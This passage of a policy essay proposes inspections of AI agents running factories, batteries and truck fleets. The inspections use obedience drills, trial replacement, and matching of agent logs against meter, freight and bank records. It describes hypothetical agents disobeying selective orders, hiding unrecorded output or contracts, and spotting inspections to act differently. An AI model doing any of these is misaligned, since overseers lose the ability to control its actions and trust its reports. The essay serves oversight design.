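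Three orders are a small sample. If an agent ignored one order in five at random, it would pass all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The inspector would need 14 orders to reduce that probability below 5 per cent. An agent that ignored only orders that conflicted with its goals could pass any number of harmless ones. At least one order should therefore concern something important, such as delaying the contract for a second factory by a month, even though this costs more.

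An active owner already produces some of this evidence. In the first version of Harrow Cells, an inspector could use repair invoices to confirm that the maintenance schedule changed last spring, and skip part of the drill.

### Replacing the agent for a day

A firm might be unable to do without an agent even if the agent obeys every order. A trial replacement tests for this. Another developer's agent, or a team of people, first receives the same information as the current agent and writes down what it would do, without controlling anything. The replacement then takes over the trucks for a day, the battery for a night and one production line for a shift.

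The trial would show whether the firm can transfer its passwords, whether anybody has written down how the plant works, and whether its suppliers will take orders from someone else. Replacing the whole agent at once could cost $6 million by the earlier estimate, so handing over one asset at a time makes more sense. Engineers should keep control of the safety systems throughout, since an inexperienced operator could start a fire in a battery factory.

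A second copy of the same model might keep the plant running smoothly, but it would be a poor replacement because it could share the first agent's habits and blind spots, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's.

### Meters, freight and payments

Between drills, inspectors can compare the agent's logs with records that other companies keep. The grid operator meters what the battery buys and sells, carriers record deliveries, and the bank records payments.

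Suppose each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity needs 2 kilograms of cathode powder. According to the agent's log, the factory made 500,000 kilowatt-hours of batteries last month, which would take 1,000 tonnes. Carriers delivered 1,300 tonnes, and the warehouse stock grew by 100. That leaves 200 tonnes unexplained. The cause might be waste, theft, a wrong figure or batteries that the agent made without recording them, but an inspector would know which shipments to ask about.

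Payments can be compared in the same way. If the bank paid a builder who does not appear in the owner's monthly report, the owner may not know about the second factory.

The inspector has to get these records directly from the bank and the carriers, because copies from the agent would add nothing. A log outside the agent's control would also help. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe an *oversight layer* that monitors an agent's actions and lets a person step in. This layer could also record what that person approved.

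Matching records prove only that the log is accurate. If the agent openly signed contracts that the owner had forbidden, the log, the bank statement and the builder's invoices would still match. Comparing records is therefore better than a drill for finding concealment, but worse for finding disobedience.

### Costs and objections

Companies would worry first about trade secrets. The agent's instructions might contain the firm's bidding strategy, and freight records would reveal its suppliers. Most of these records could stay at the firm, where an inspector would read them without taking copies. The government might hold only the names of the people and companies that can change the agent. A firm could still reasonably fear that an inspector would later work for a competitor, so the rules would need penalties for leaks.

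The cost for small firms could be out of proportion to the danger they pose. Suppose a visit takes two inspectors three days. Visiting a million AI-run firms every year would take about 27,000 inspectors, while visiting only the 5,000 with large physical assets would take about 135. Visiting a random fifth of those 5,000 each year would take about 27. Limiting visits to firms with large physical assets also keeps the number of false alarms manageable.

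Owners might rehearse for inspections. Some rehearsal is useful, because owners get better at giving orders and firms that practise replacing their agent become less dependent on it. Rehearsal becomes a problem if the agent learns to recognise an inspection, because it could then behave differently during one. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Inspectors should likewise vary the orders and keep checking the meters after the inspection ends.

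State surveillance is the most serious objection. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that governments could force companies to reveal who uses particular AI systems, or try to impose rules on individual instances. A government with a complete record of direction could also find out whom to pressure to stop a newspaper's printing plant or a critic's delivery firm. Inspectors could use drills to harass a company. A law could reduce these risks by choosing firms at random, requiring a court order for anything beyond the one-page record, and letting firms appeal to a judge. In a country with weak courts, these protections might do little, and it might be better not to collect the records at all.

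### Which firms to include

Thresholds in physical units would limit most of these costs. A law might start with:

- power plants and grid batteries of at least 10 megawatts;
- fleets of at least 50 heavy trucks;
- factories with a grid connection of at least 5 megawatts.

These figures are illustrative, and a government would have to adjust them after counting the firms above each threshold. Harrow Cells would qualify because of its battery and trucks, and probably also because of its factory. Andon Market, the Stockholm café and Skyfall's online businesses would be exempt. Lithuania's 100-kilowatt threshold works for a rule that grid operators apply when they connect equipment, but it would cover far too many sites for inspectors to visit.

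The thresholds should apply to operators as well as owners. A supplier whose agent runs 300 one-megawatt batteries for different small businesses would then have to file a record for all of them, even though none of the owners would have to.
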